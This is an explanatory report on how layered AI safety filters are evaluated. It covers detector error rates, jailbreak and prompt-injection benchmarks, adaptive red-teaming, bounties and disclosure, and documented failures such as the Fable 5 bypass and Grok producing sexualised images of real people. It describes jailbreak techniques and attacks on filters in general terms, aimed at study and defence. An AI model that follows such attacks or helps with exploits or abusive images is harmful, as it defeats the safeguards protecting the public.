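| Input | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless, share flagged* | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
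| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Harmful, share missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe is at least as good as the judge on half of these inputs and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, ranges from about 98% on known jailbreaks to 58% on attacks that another model had worked into a story. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. Their results nonetheless informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

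They also combined the probe with the judge. Requests with a low probe score pass, those with a high score count as attacks, and the rest go to the judge. When 8% of requests went to the judge, the combined error was lower than for either part alone, though the margins of error are wide. The combined error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator more concerned about misses might prefer other thresholds.

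Google's probe can thus flag a request on its own, while Anthropic's cannot. OpenAI has used a third arrangement. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first determines whether the text is about biology, and a second one, which uses more compute, examines the texts that are. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, and the first stage doesn't have to detect jailbreak techniques. But harmless biology texts, such as students' homework, also go to the second stage, and a biological question disguised as something else may never get there. Cunningham and colleagues give no error rates for OpenAI's system.

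The published figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because each company measured its own system on its own data. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all traffic that a complete pipeline flagged for weapons content. Google's 0.7% is for one probe on coding requests, which resemble cyberattacks much more than most conversations resemble chemical weapons research.

### Adversarial training without a distance

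Training a filter on rewritten attacks resembles adversarial training for images because in both, the altered examples keep their original labels. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers generally caught more attacks with more rewriting methods, more training data and larger models.

Sharma and colleagues train their classifier on a sample of attacks, some built from a set of known techniques and others invented by a language model. A technique outside that set may still succeed. In adversarial training, by contrast, an image classifier learns from the worst input changes found for its current weights.

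There is also no useful measure of distance between texts. Translating a harmful question into French changes nearly every word but leaves it just as harmful, while adding the word "gas" to a request for a mustard recipe makes it harmful. An image researcher can assume that a change of 8/255 preserves the correct label, but a text researcher has to check. Sharma and colleagues give both the original and the rewritten question to a model without refusal training and discard the rewritten one if the two answers have too little in common. This check relies on a language model's judgement in place of the limit ε used for images, and that judgement can be wrong.

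Harmfulness also comes in degrees, unlike the correctness of an image label. In many of the more successful reports on the prototype, participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or drew out answers so long that they included some of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, and that the participants had mainly exploited the grading.

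The same text can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. A question about how thieves exploited a software flaw in 2017 is ordinary study material for a security course, but it could also be the first step in a conversation that becomes an attack. Kramár and colleagues include harmless conversations of this kind in their training data. In testing, the selected probe still flags 11.5% of such conversations and misses 26.3% of those that turn harmful.

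### Removing one stage at a time

A pipeline's overall result does not show which stages contribute to it. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested several stages separately and in three combinations on 1,456 attack prompts, using the any-flag rule.

One stage is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weights for the words and phrases in a prompt. Another combines two ready-made classifiers, one for toxic language and one for jailbreaks. Other stages search a database for similar stored attacks and look for a set of text patterns. ShieldGemma-2B, a safeguard model from Google, checks text against written guidelines. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

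| Stage or combination | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Ready-made classifiers | 50.6% | 5.5% |
| SVM | 96.5% | 13.0% |
| Ready-made classifiers, database | 50.6% | at least 5.5% |
| Ready-made classifiers, database, patterns, ShieldGemma-2B | 65.7% | at least 5.5% |
| Ready-made classifiers, database, SVM | 96.5% | at least 13.0% |

The lower limits in the last column follow from the any-flag rule. Rao and colleagues misread part of these results. They count a harmless prompt as the positive case but take the 96.5% to mean that the SVM rarely blocks harmless prompts, when it blocks about one in eight of them. They also call ShieldGemma too strict, although it let through more than 95% of the attacks.

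Removing the SVM from the last combination cuts the number of blocked attacks from 1,405 to 737, while removing the other two stages leaves it at 1,405. Those two stages apparently caught nothing that the SVM missed, so they could add only false alarms and delay. The database didn't help the ready-made classifiers either. The fourth and fifth combinations in the table differ by 220 blocked attacks. ShieldGemma catches 67 alone, so it can account for at most 67 of the difference. The text patterns must have caught at least 153 attacks that the ready-made classifiers and the database missed, though Rao and colleagues never report results for the patterns alone.

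The SVM's lead over ShieldGemma may not carry over to other data, because the SVM was trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts and ShieldGemma was not. Some of the attacks try to take over an application without asking for anything harmful, so they may not break any of the guidelines that ShieldGemma applies. The collection was fixed in advance, so the test included no attacks adapted to the filters.

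Rao and colleagues then sent the prompts that got past each combination to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Of the 719 that passed the ready-made classifiers and the database, only 15 succeeded; the model resisted the other 704. None of the 51 that passed the combination with the SVM succeeded, but if those 51 had been as likely to succeed as the 719, there would still have been a 34% chance of no successes. The SVM clearly reduced the number of attacks that reached the model, but the perfect final score was due in large part to the model's own refusals and perhaps to luck.

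## How to test a pipeline of filters

A good test of a pipeline measures how much effort an attacker needs to get a useful harmful answer, with the filters set to refuse no more ordinary requests than the operator can accept. Counting how many old attacks the filters block is much easier, but an attacker who studies the filters will also try new ones.

### Six steps and the errors they expose

| Step | Error it exposes |
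|---|---|
| 1. Fix the harm, and the attacker's knowledge and effort | a definition of success that shifts once the results are in |
| 2. Fix the false-positive rate on real traffic | filters that stop attacks by refusing ordinary users |
| 3. Test each part alone | a weak part hidden behind a strong one |
| 4. Test the whole pipeline | shared misses, and faults in the connections between parts |
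| 5. Remove one part at a time | parts that add false alarms or delay but no protection |
| 6. Let testers adapt to the complete pipeline | protection that works only against known attacks |

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, suggests taking the definition of harm from a company's own rules. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The company should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions. For a chatbot that must not help with chemical weapons, the attacker might be a chemistry graduate with ten accounts and 100 hours, who sees the answers but not the filters' scores. The requirement might be that this attacker gets detailed answers to at most two of ten test questions. The company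 should decide beforehand whether an answer with half the detail counts as detailed.

The next step is to measure the false-positive rate. On a service with a million ordinary requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrongly flagged requests a day. Measuring such a low rate takes a large sample. If a filter flags 10 of 10,000 ordinary requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

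A new model also writes different answers, so an output filter may flag more or less than it did with the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate such changes before release. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new last reply to each, and labelled these replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 of them would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5 itself, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI counted unsafe replies, but running a filter on the replayed conversations would show how often it raises false alarms on ordinary ones.

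Unless filters are compared at the same false-positive rate, a stricter filter can look like a more accurate one. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. Even a filter that flagged requests at random would block ten times as many harmful ones if it flagged ten times as many requests overall.

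Testers switch off the other parts of a pipeline to test one part alone, which is why OpenAI attacks its models without their outer filters. OpenAI reports that, on its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A test of the complete pipeline could have hidden much of this improvement, because the filters might have blocked many of the requests that Sol accepted. But testers can't calculate the pipeline's miss rate by multiplying Astra's 8.5% miss rate by those of the filters, because the layers may miss the same requests.

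The whole pipeline therefore needs its own test, and a company may have several versions of the pipeline. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards in different products. It also observes that current evaluations focus on the model and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release.

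Removing filters one at a time gives a fair comparison only if the false-positive rate stays the same. Suppose an input filter catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and adding an output filter raises the detection rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 1%. If the input filter alone could catch 94% with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the output filter adds only one percentage point, rather than five, at that rate.

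Finally, the testers study the complete pipeline and design attacks for it. Without this step, Carlini and Wagner would have concluded that some of the ten detectors they re-tested still worked. The pipeline built in *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) stopped every attack of a standard kind on a set of harmful queries, but failed on 71% of those queries when the attacks targeted all its layers.

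If the operator then repairs the pipeline, the testers have to start again. OpenAI re-ran earlier jailbreaks against Astra to check that old weaknesses had not returned, and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. If testers only re-ran old jailbreaks, a company could pass by learning to recognise those particular prompts.

### Why a high AUC is not enough

Operators of large services need false-positive rates of 1% or far less, and the AUC hardly reflects performance at those rates. It gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. A detector that caught no attacks at false-positive rates below 1% and all attacks at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99.

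Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how much this matters for real detectors. Prompt injection is text meant to make a language model ignore its operator's instructions, and it may appear in a web page or document that the model reads. They trained their detectors on 694 prompts and averaged the results over three different splits of the data.

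One evaluation used four test sets. One came from the same sources as the training data. Another combined harmful requests and ordinary instructions from new sources. In the "look-alikes" set, the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The largest set had 1,993 ordinary prompt injections and the same number of harmless prompts.

Each table cell gives the AUC, then the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate. TF-IDF here is a linear classifier on words and word pairs. BGE turns a prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a simple classifier takes those numbers as input. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models trained further for this task.

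| Detector | Same sources | New sources | Look-alikes | Ordinary injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.90, 28% | 0.67, 11% | 0.92, 23% | 0.74, 4% |
| BGE | 0.93, 51% | 0.83, 19% | 0.65, 1% | 0.80, 6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.98, 55% | 0.87, 44% | 0.83, 11% | 0.84, 10% |
| DeBERTa | 0.99, 74% | 0.85, 34% | 0.88, 35% | 0.82, 10% |

RoBERTa missed 45% of the attacks despite an AUC of 0.98. On ordinary injections, BGE had an AUC of 0.80 and missed 94%. The worst case was a detector that combined several models, which had an AUC of 0.91 on prompts from the same sources but caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

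The AUC can also rank the wrong detector higher. On the look-alikes, TF-IDF had a higher AUC than DeBERTa but caught fewer attacks, though this reversal is not certain because DeBERTa's catch rate there varied a lot with the training data (a standard deviation of 19 points). No detector did best everywhere. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain, caught 33% of ordinary injections at a false-positive rate of 5%, more than any detector they had trained. On the look-alikes, it caught one attack in 339.

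They suspect that poor calibration (detector scores that do not match real probabilities) is largely to blame, though they did not test this directly. Poor calibration seems unlikely to explain the table, because the usual recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the scores without changing their order, and the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on that order. The more basic problem is that a few harmless prompts score higher than most of the attacks.

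Even the catch rates in the table may be too optimistic. Akinrele and Gowda calculated them with thresholds chosen after the detectors had scored each test set, whereas an operator must choose the threshold beforehand, on traffic that may look different. The test set from the same sources also contains only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is 2.5% of them, and the set is too small to reliably measure performance at a 1% false alarm rate.

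### Effort and usefulness

With the false-positive rate fixed, the basic measure is attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from the pipeline. It means little unless the attackers' effort is also reported. A 5% success rate is alarming after ten minutes of trying but may be acceptable after a month of expert work. Testers should therefore report success as a curve against effort, for example the share of attackers who succeed within 1, 10 and 100 hours.

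A related measure is how long a tester takes to find a first universal jailbreak. Most testers may never find one, and the calculation has to include them. Suppose three of ten testers succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours. Two give up after 20 hours, and five are still trying when the test ends after 40 hours.

The three successful searches took 16 hours on average, but that figure ignores the seven testers who found nothing. Dividing three by ten gives 30%, but this assumes that the two who gave up at 20 hours would have found nothing in the next 20. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each tester only for as long as they kept working. Nine of ten got past the 5-hour mark without success, eight of the remaining nine got past 12 hours, and five of the six still at work got past 30:

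$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{5}{6}\approx 67\%$$

By this estimate, a third of such testers would succeed within 40 hours. The method assumes that those who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who continued. If people tend to stop when they are making no progress, the true share is lower.

Testers can also measure effort in money, which lets them compare human and automated attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers attacked all four under identical conditions, and the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. As with the testers who were still searching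 after 40 hours, this result gives only a lower limit, and only for the attacks FAR.AI ran. A state or a well-funded group could easily spend more than $14,000.

The unit used to measure an attacker's effort also determines which attackers a result describes. Hours of expert work are a poor guide to what a novice can do, because a novice may never find a working attack or may copy a prompt from the internet. A count of queries matters most if the operator suspends accounts after repeated flags.

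An answer that gets past the filters may still be wrong. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions, and two jailbreaks each get all ten. Each answer has a 50% chance of being right with the first jailbreak and a 95% chance with the second. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.1% with the first and 60% with the second. A test that only counts refusals would give the two jailbreaks the same danger rating.

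Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks garble a request so badly that the model answers it poorly. Testers can measure this loss of accuracy by asking a model without safeguards the same questions and comparing the results. GovAI recommends that companies report both how easily attackers can get past their safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.

### What 300 clean trials prove

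Suppose the testers run $n$ independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack had a probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the attack success rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. A single success in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

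The same bound applies to false positives. If a filter flags none of 40 harmless prompts, as in Akinrele and Gowda's test set, its true false-positive rate could still be about 7%.

Testers can easily overestimate $n$. Writing ten versions of each of 30 attack ideas gives them 300 prompts, but if all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. Varying the harmful question while reusing the same trick causes the same problem.

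Even with 300 independent trials, the bound covers only attacks drawn from the same mix as the trials. If every trial used a role-playing story in English, the result gives no bound on how often a question in code or in another language would succeed. An attacker will look for whatever the testers left out. Running more trials of the same kind lowers the bound but doesn't extend it to new kinds of attack.

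*Declare and Justify* (2024) raises a similar problem with tests of what AI systems can do. Testers often replace a dangerous task with a simpler one, and conclude that a system that fails the simpler task cannot do the dangerous one. This conclusion does not follow if there is a route to the dangerous task that the testers did not foresee. To rule out such routes for misuse, testers need to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, which takes a lot of specialist knowledge. A report of zero filter failures should therefore list the kinds of attack tried and explain why the testers believe those are the ones that matter.

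Tramèr's comparison with known classifiers can show that a claim about an image detector is implausible without anyone having to attack the detector. Operators of language filters can't use this comparison because there is no useful measure of distance between texts. They depend instead on people and programs that keep finding new kinds of attack.

### Experts, prizes and a government institute

Expert red-teamers, who attack a system at its owner's request, can build on a partial success and notice weaknesses that no fixed test covers. Their time is expensive, so companies add automated searches. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert and outside testers and also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks. The figure shows serious effort, but a search that keeps trying variations on the same few ideas can miss a simple attack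 of another kind, however much computing time it uses.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for successful attacks, which brings in ideas that the company's own testers lack. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt that got answers to all five questions about biological safety, from a fresh conversation and without setting off moderation, with smaller rewards for partial success. Researchers had to apply and show relevant experience. The bounty covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or the API.

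If nobody claims such a prize, the safeguards may be strong, the prize may be too low, or participants may have given up quickly. The operator can tell these apart only by recording how much effort participants made. Anthropic, for instance, estimated how many hours participants had spent attacking its first prototype. Paying in full only for the first universal jailbreak also gives people little reason to look for a second.

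Companies choose the rules of their own bounties, which is one argument for having a government institute run tests too. In its principles, AISI asks companies for evidence on their safeguards, either together or separately. Outside testers should produce this evidence or at least review it. AISI also asks companies to plan regular reassessments and, finally, to explain why the evidence is sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, gives a worked example of this explanation.

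AISI has also tested safeguards itself, with the cooperation of leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The jailbroken model's answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreaks did little to reduce the model's abilities.

In two tests on biological misuse, with systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The expert used an already public weakness on the older system but had to find a new universal jailbreak for the newer one. The 7 hours therefore measure the time needed to discover a jailbreak. If someone published the new jailbreak, others could probably reuse it within minutes until the company fixed the weakness.

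Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. AISI found that progress was much more limited outside biological misuse, and that some recent systems were still vulnerable to simple, widely known jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model for which finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company that reported only the 5 hours would mislead anyone worried about a different harm.

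A more capable model does not by itself bring better protection. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. A more capable model can weaken a pipeline if the filters stay the same, because it may be able to interpret a language or code that a less capable filter cannot. The operator should therefore repeat the test after upgrading the model, even if the filters have not changed.

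Automation will probably make hours of expert work a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a tool like this depends less on hours of skilled work than on queries, money and accounts that don't get banned too soon.

### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

A company could fairly object that the testers know too much. Real attackers don't have the filters' weights, can't see their scores, and lose their accounts if they trigger too many flags. A pipeline that fails against testers with these advantages may still work well against real attackers.

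But attackers may not need much information. When McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks without any access to the target pipeline, 33% of them succeeded. That is less than half the success rate with access, so secrecy helped, but not enough for an operator to rely on it. Their target was a research system, though, and a commercial pipeline that its operator updates often might resist attacks better.

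Real attackers also have more time. A test may last a few weeks and involve a few dozen people, while attackers can work on a popular chatbot for as long as it is online and share what they learn. Giving testers inside information makes up for some of this by saving them weeks of working out how the filters behave. With it, they may find in a day a weakness that outsiders would find in a year.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a full-knowledge result as a forecast. If informed testers succeed on 60% of requests, that doesn't mean 60% of ordinary misuse gets through. Testing at several levels of knowledge is more informative. Suppose testers succeed on 2% of requests when they see only the chatbot's answers and on 60% when they also see the filters' scores. The pipeline's protection depends heavily on keeping those scores secret, so the operator should watch for leaks and for users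 who probe the filters systematically, and be ready to retrain the filters quickly.

### Disclosing what testers find

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such practices can help with AI safeguards. An AI company can often start the same way. OpenAI, for instance, reproduces reported jailbreaks, works on a fix and tests again.

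A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely by correcting a few lines of code, but a filter retrained on a jailbreak may block the reported prompt and still miss close variants. The same technique may also work on other companies' models, so reporting it to only one company leaves the others exposed, while publishing it also informs attackers. AISI's 10-minute test shows how little time an attack can take once its method is public.

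Testers can publish the results without the method. They could let outsiders compare systems, without helping them break in, by reporting the kind of harm, the attackers' knowledge, the hours or money spent, the false-positive rate, the accuracy of the answers and the outcome of the retest. AISI does something similar when it reports how long its attacks took but withholds the details of high-risk tasks. Outsiders then can't repeat the test and have to trust the result, which is easier if the company did not choose or pay the testers.

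Waiting for a fix makes less sense with open-weight models. AISI points out that developers can't repair released models because they no longer control the copies, and that users can switch off any filters around them. A private warning before publication therefore helps only operators who run the model behind their own filters and have time to update them.

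## Documented failures of multi-part moderation and safety filters

Moderation systems often fail for reasons largely unrelated to crafted inputs. In two of five documented failures between 2019 and 2026, people altered a video or worded a request so that it got past a filter. In the other three, a reviewer put the wrong image in a database, or a company left some routes to its model without the protection it applied elsewhere.

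### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook had a classifier that looked for suicide and other harmful acts in videos. Users could also report videos, and reviewers looked first at reports about live ones. The company also stored a hash of each video it had already banned, the kind of fingerprint that stateful monitors use to find near-copies.

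Facebook's classifier missed the broadcast of the New Zealand terrorist attack. Rosen (2019), writing for Facebook in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, explained that such a classifier needs many thousands of training examples and that videos of this kind are rare. Hash matching couldn't detect the video either, because it was new.

The remaining safeguard was user reports, but no one reported the video while it was live, when it had fewer than 200 views. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook sped up the review of recently ended broadcasts only if the user gave suicide as the reason, and this user had given another. The company removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

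Making the classifier more sensitive would have produced more false alarms. Rosen points out that live-streamed video games can look similar to a real attack, and that thousands of false alarms could cause reviewers to miss the real one. People start millions of live broadcasts on Facebook every day, so even a very low false-positive rate could produce that many.

Copies of the video then spread, and Facebook matched new uploads against the hash of the original. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them, so about one in five of the copies it found had got past the upload check. Neither figure includes copies that Facebook never found, so the true share was probably higher.

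Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. One group kept re-editing it to defeat the matching. Many other people changed it without meaning to, for example by filming a television or recording their own screen. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, also describes screen recordings as harder to detect.

Facebook responded by adding an experimental system that matched the soundtrack, which often stays the same when someone films a screen. It did not say how many copies this caught. It also shared the 800 versions with other companies through a common database and began reconsidering which reports should get a faster review. It rejected a broadcast delay like those some television stations use, because a delay would also hold up the user reports that help the company alert emergency services.

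### A cartoon in the wrong database

The same matching technology can also remove harmless posts. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against moderation decisions by Meta, Facebook's parent company, ruled on one such case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank, or database of hashes, for content linked to criminal organisations.

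Meta had several safeguards against such a mistake. Two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this bank, users could appeal to a human reviewer, and an automatic alert was supposed to catch banked images with many successful appeals.

The first safeguard failed when, as Meta told the Board, a reviewer entered the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Either a second reviewer agreed with the mistake, or the two-reviewer rule did not work as Meta described it. The matching system then worked as designed and removed every identical copy it found.

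Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). But a successful appeal restored only one post and left the cartoon in the bank, so the system kept removing other copies. The alert reached Meta's engineers at about the time the user's post came down, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's attention.

The 215 appeals don't show how many posts Meta removed, because many users never appeal. Meta knows the total but barred the Board from publishing it. The appeals do give a rough idea of how consistent the reviewers were. Reviewers judged the same image each time but still got it wrong in five of the 215 cases. In the case before the Board, the reviewer upheld the removal but decided that the cartoon broke a different rule.

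After the Board took the case, Meta restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on the accounts. Meta wrote in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that it expected more of its teams to adopt a "circuit breaker", which suspends a banked image after a few successful appeals until someone reviews it again. It said teams can also protect harmless images from removal by moving them to an "ignore" bank.

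Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks under each policy, arguing that the figures would be misleading because later steps can correct earlier errors. The cartoon case is weak support for that argument, because the later steps corrected the decisions on 210 posts but not the error that caused them all.

### Contractor chats without filters

In a safeguards plan from May 2025, Anthropic described several layers against dangerous uses of its models. These included blocking classifiers, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. The company exempted some users from the blocking only after vetting them manually.

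According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

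The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging, so no flagged exchange reached a later review. Vetting did not make up for this, because Anthropic left it to the outside firms that supplied the contractors. The company now believes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those firms. Its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

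After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 randomly chosen ones from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The search result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the search was a filter with an unknown miss rate and covered what people typed, not what the models answered. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely than before that similar gaps exist elsewhere. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

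A second incident on the same platforms supports that concern. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

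### Grok's other entrances

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 showed children.

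The main limits on the feature were on who could use it and how often. Free users of X at first had a daily allowance. On 9 January, after widespread protests, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), people could still generate images without a subscription in the separate Grok app.

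The restriction was also incomplete on X. TechSpot (2026) found that it blocked free users only when they asked Grok publicly in a reply, and that they could still reach the same editing tool in other ways through the website and mobile app. Even a complete paywall would not have protected the people in the photographs from paying users.

A few days later, X's safety team said in a statement quoted by LexisNexis that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also said it would block the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal. On 15 January, however, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images on X by another route, although X had said only subscribers could.

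### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the suspension concerned the model's filters. Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

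Fable 5 had at least three layers. Anthropic had trained the model to decline dangerous requests, classifiers checked the requests and answers, and staff or systems analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The reported technique got past the classifiers, and the model answered instead of refusing. Later analysis can help catch repeated misuse, but it comes too late to stop a first answer.

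The seriousness of this incident is open to dispute. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin and exposed routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic also says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this reading, and the government's letter did not detail its concern.

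Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though that figure covers only this technique. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

Anthropic later reduced false alarms on other requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a change to the filters cut the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop exploits. Much of what the Amazon researchers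 got Fable 5 to do in June would therefore no longer count as a bypass.

### What adversarial training could have prevented

The five cases contain several kinds of failure, and adversarial training addresses only some of them.

| Kind of failure | Example | Could better adversarial training have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot, altered input | edited Christchurch videos, Fable 5 bypass | partly |
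| Shared blind spot, new input | Christchurch live broadcast | probably not |
| Error copied to the next layer | Colombian police cartoon | no, and it could have made things worse |
| Route that no layer covers | Anthropic's contractors, Grok | no |
| Filter loosened because of false alarms | later Fable safeguards, with no known harm so far | perhaps, by reducing the pressure |
| Overloaded human review | reports that nobody reads | only indirectly |

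The edited videos are the clearest case for training on altered examples. A matching system trained on cropped, re-filmed and re-recorded copies should recognise more of them, much as an image classifier learns from altered photographs. Anthropic similarly trained a classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report, but it could do so only after someone had found the technique.

The live broadcast was different because nobody had disguised it. Adversarial training generates variations of examples a company already has, and Facebook had too few. The classifier and the hashes had the same weakness, since both depended on earlier examples of similar material.

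A more robust matching system would have found more altered copies of the cartoon and wrongly removed those too. Meta's system lacked a way for successful appeals to correct the bank, and a few appeals would have been enough. If reviewers wrongly restore a harmful image one time in ten, and their errors are independent, they would restore it five times in a row only once in 100,000 cases, so after five straight successful appeals the bank entry is almost certainly wrong. Meta's reviewers upheld 210 appeals before anyone removed the cartoon from the bank.

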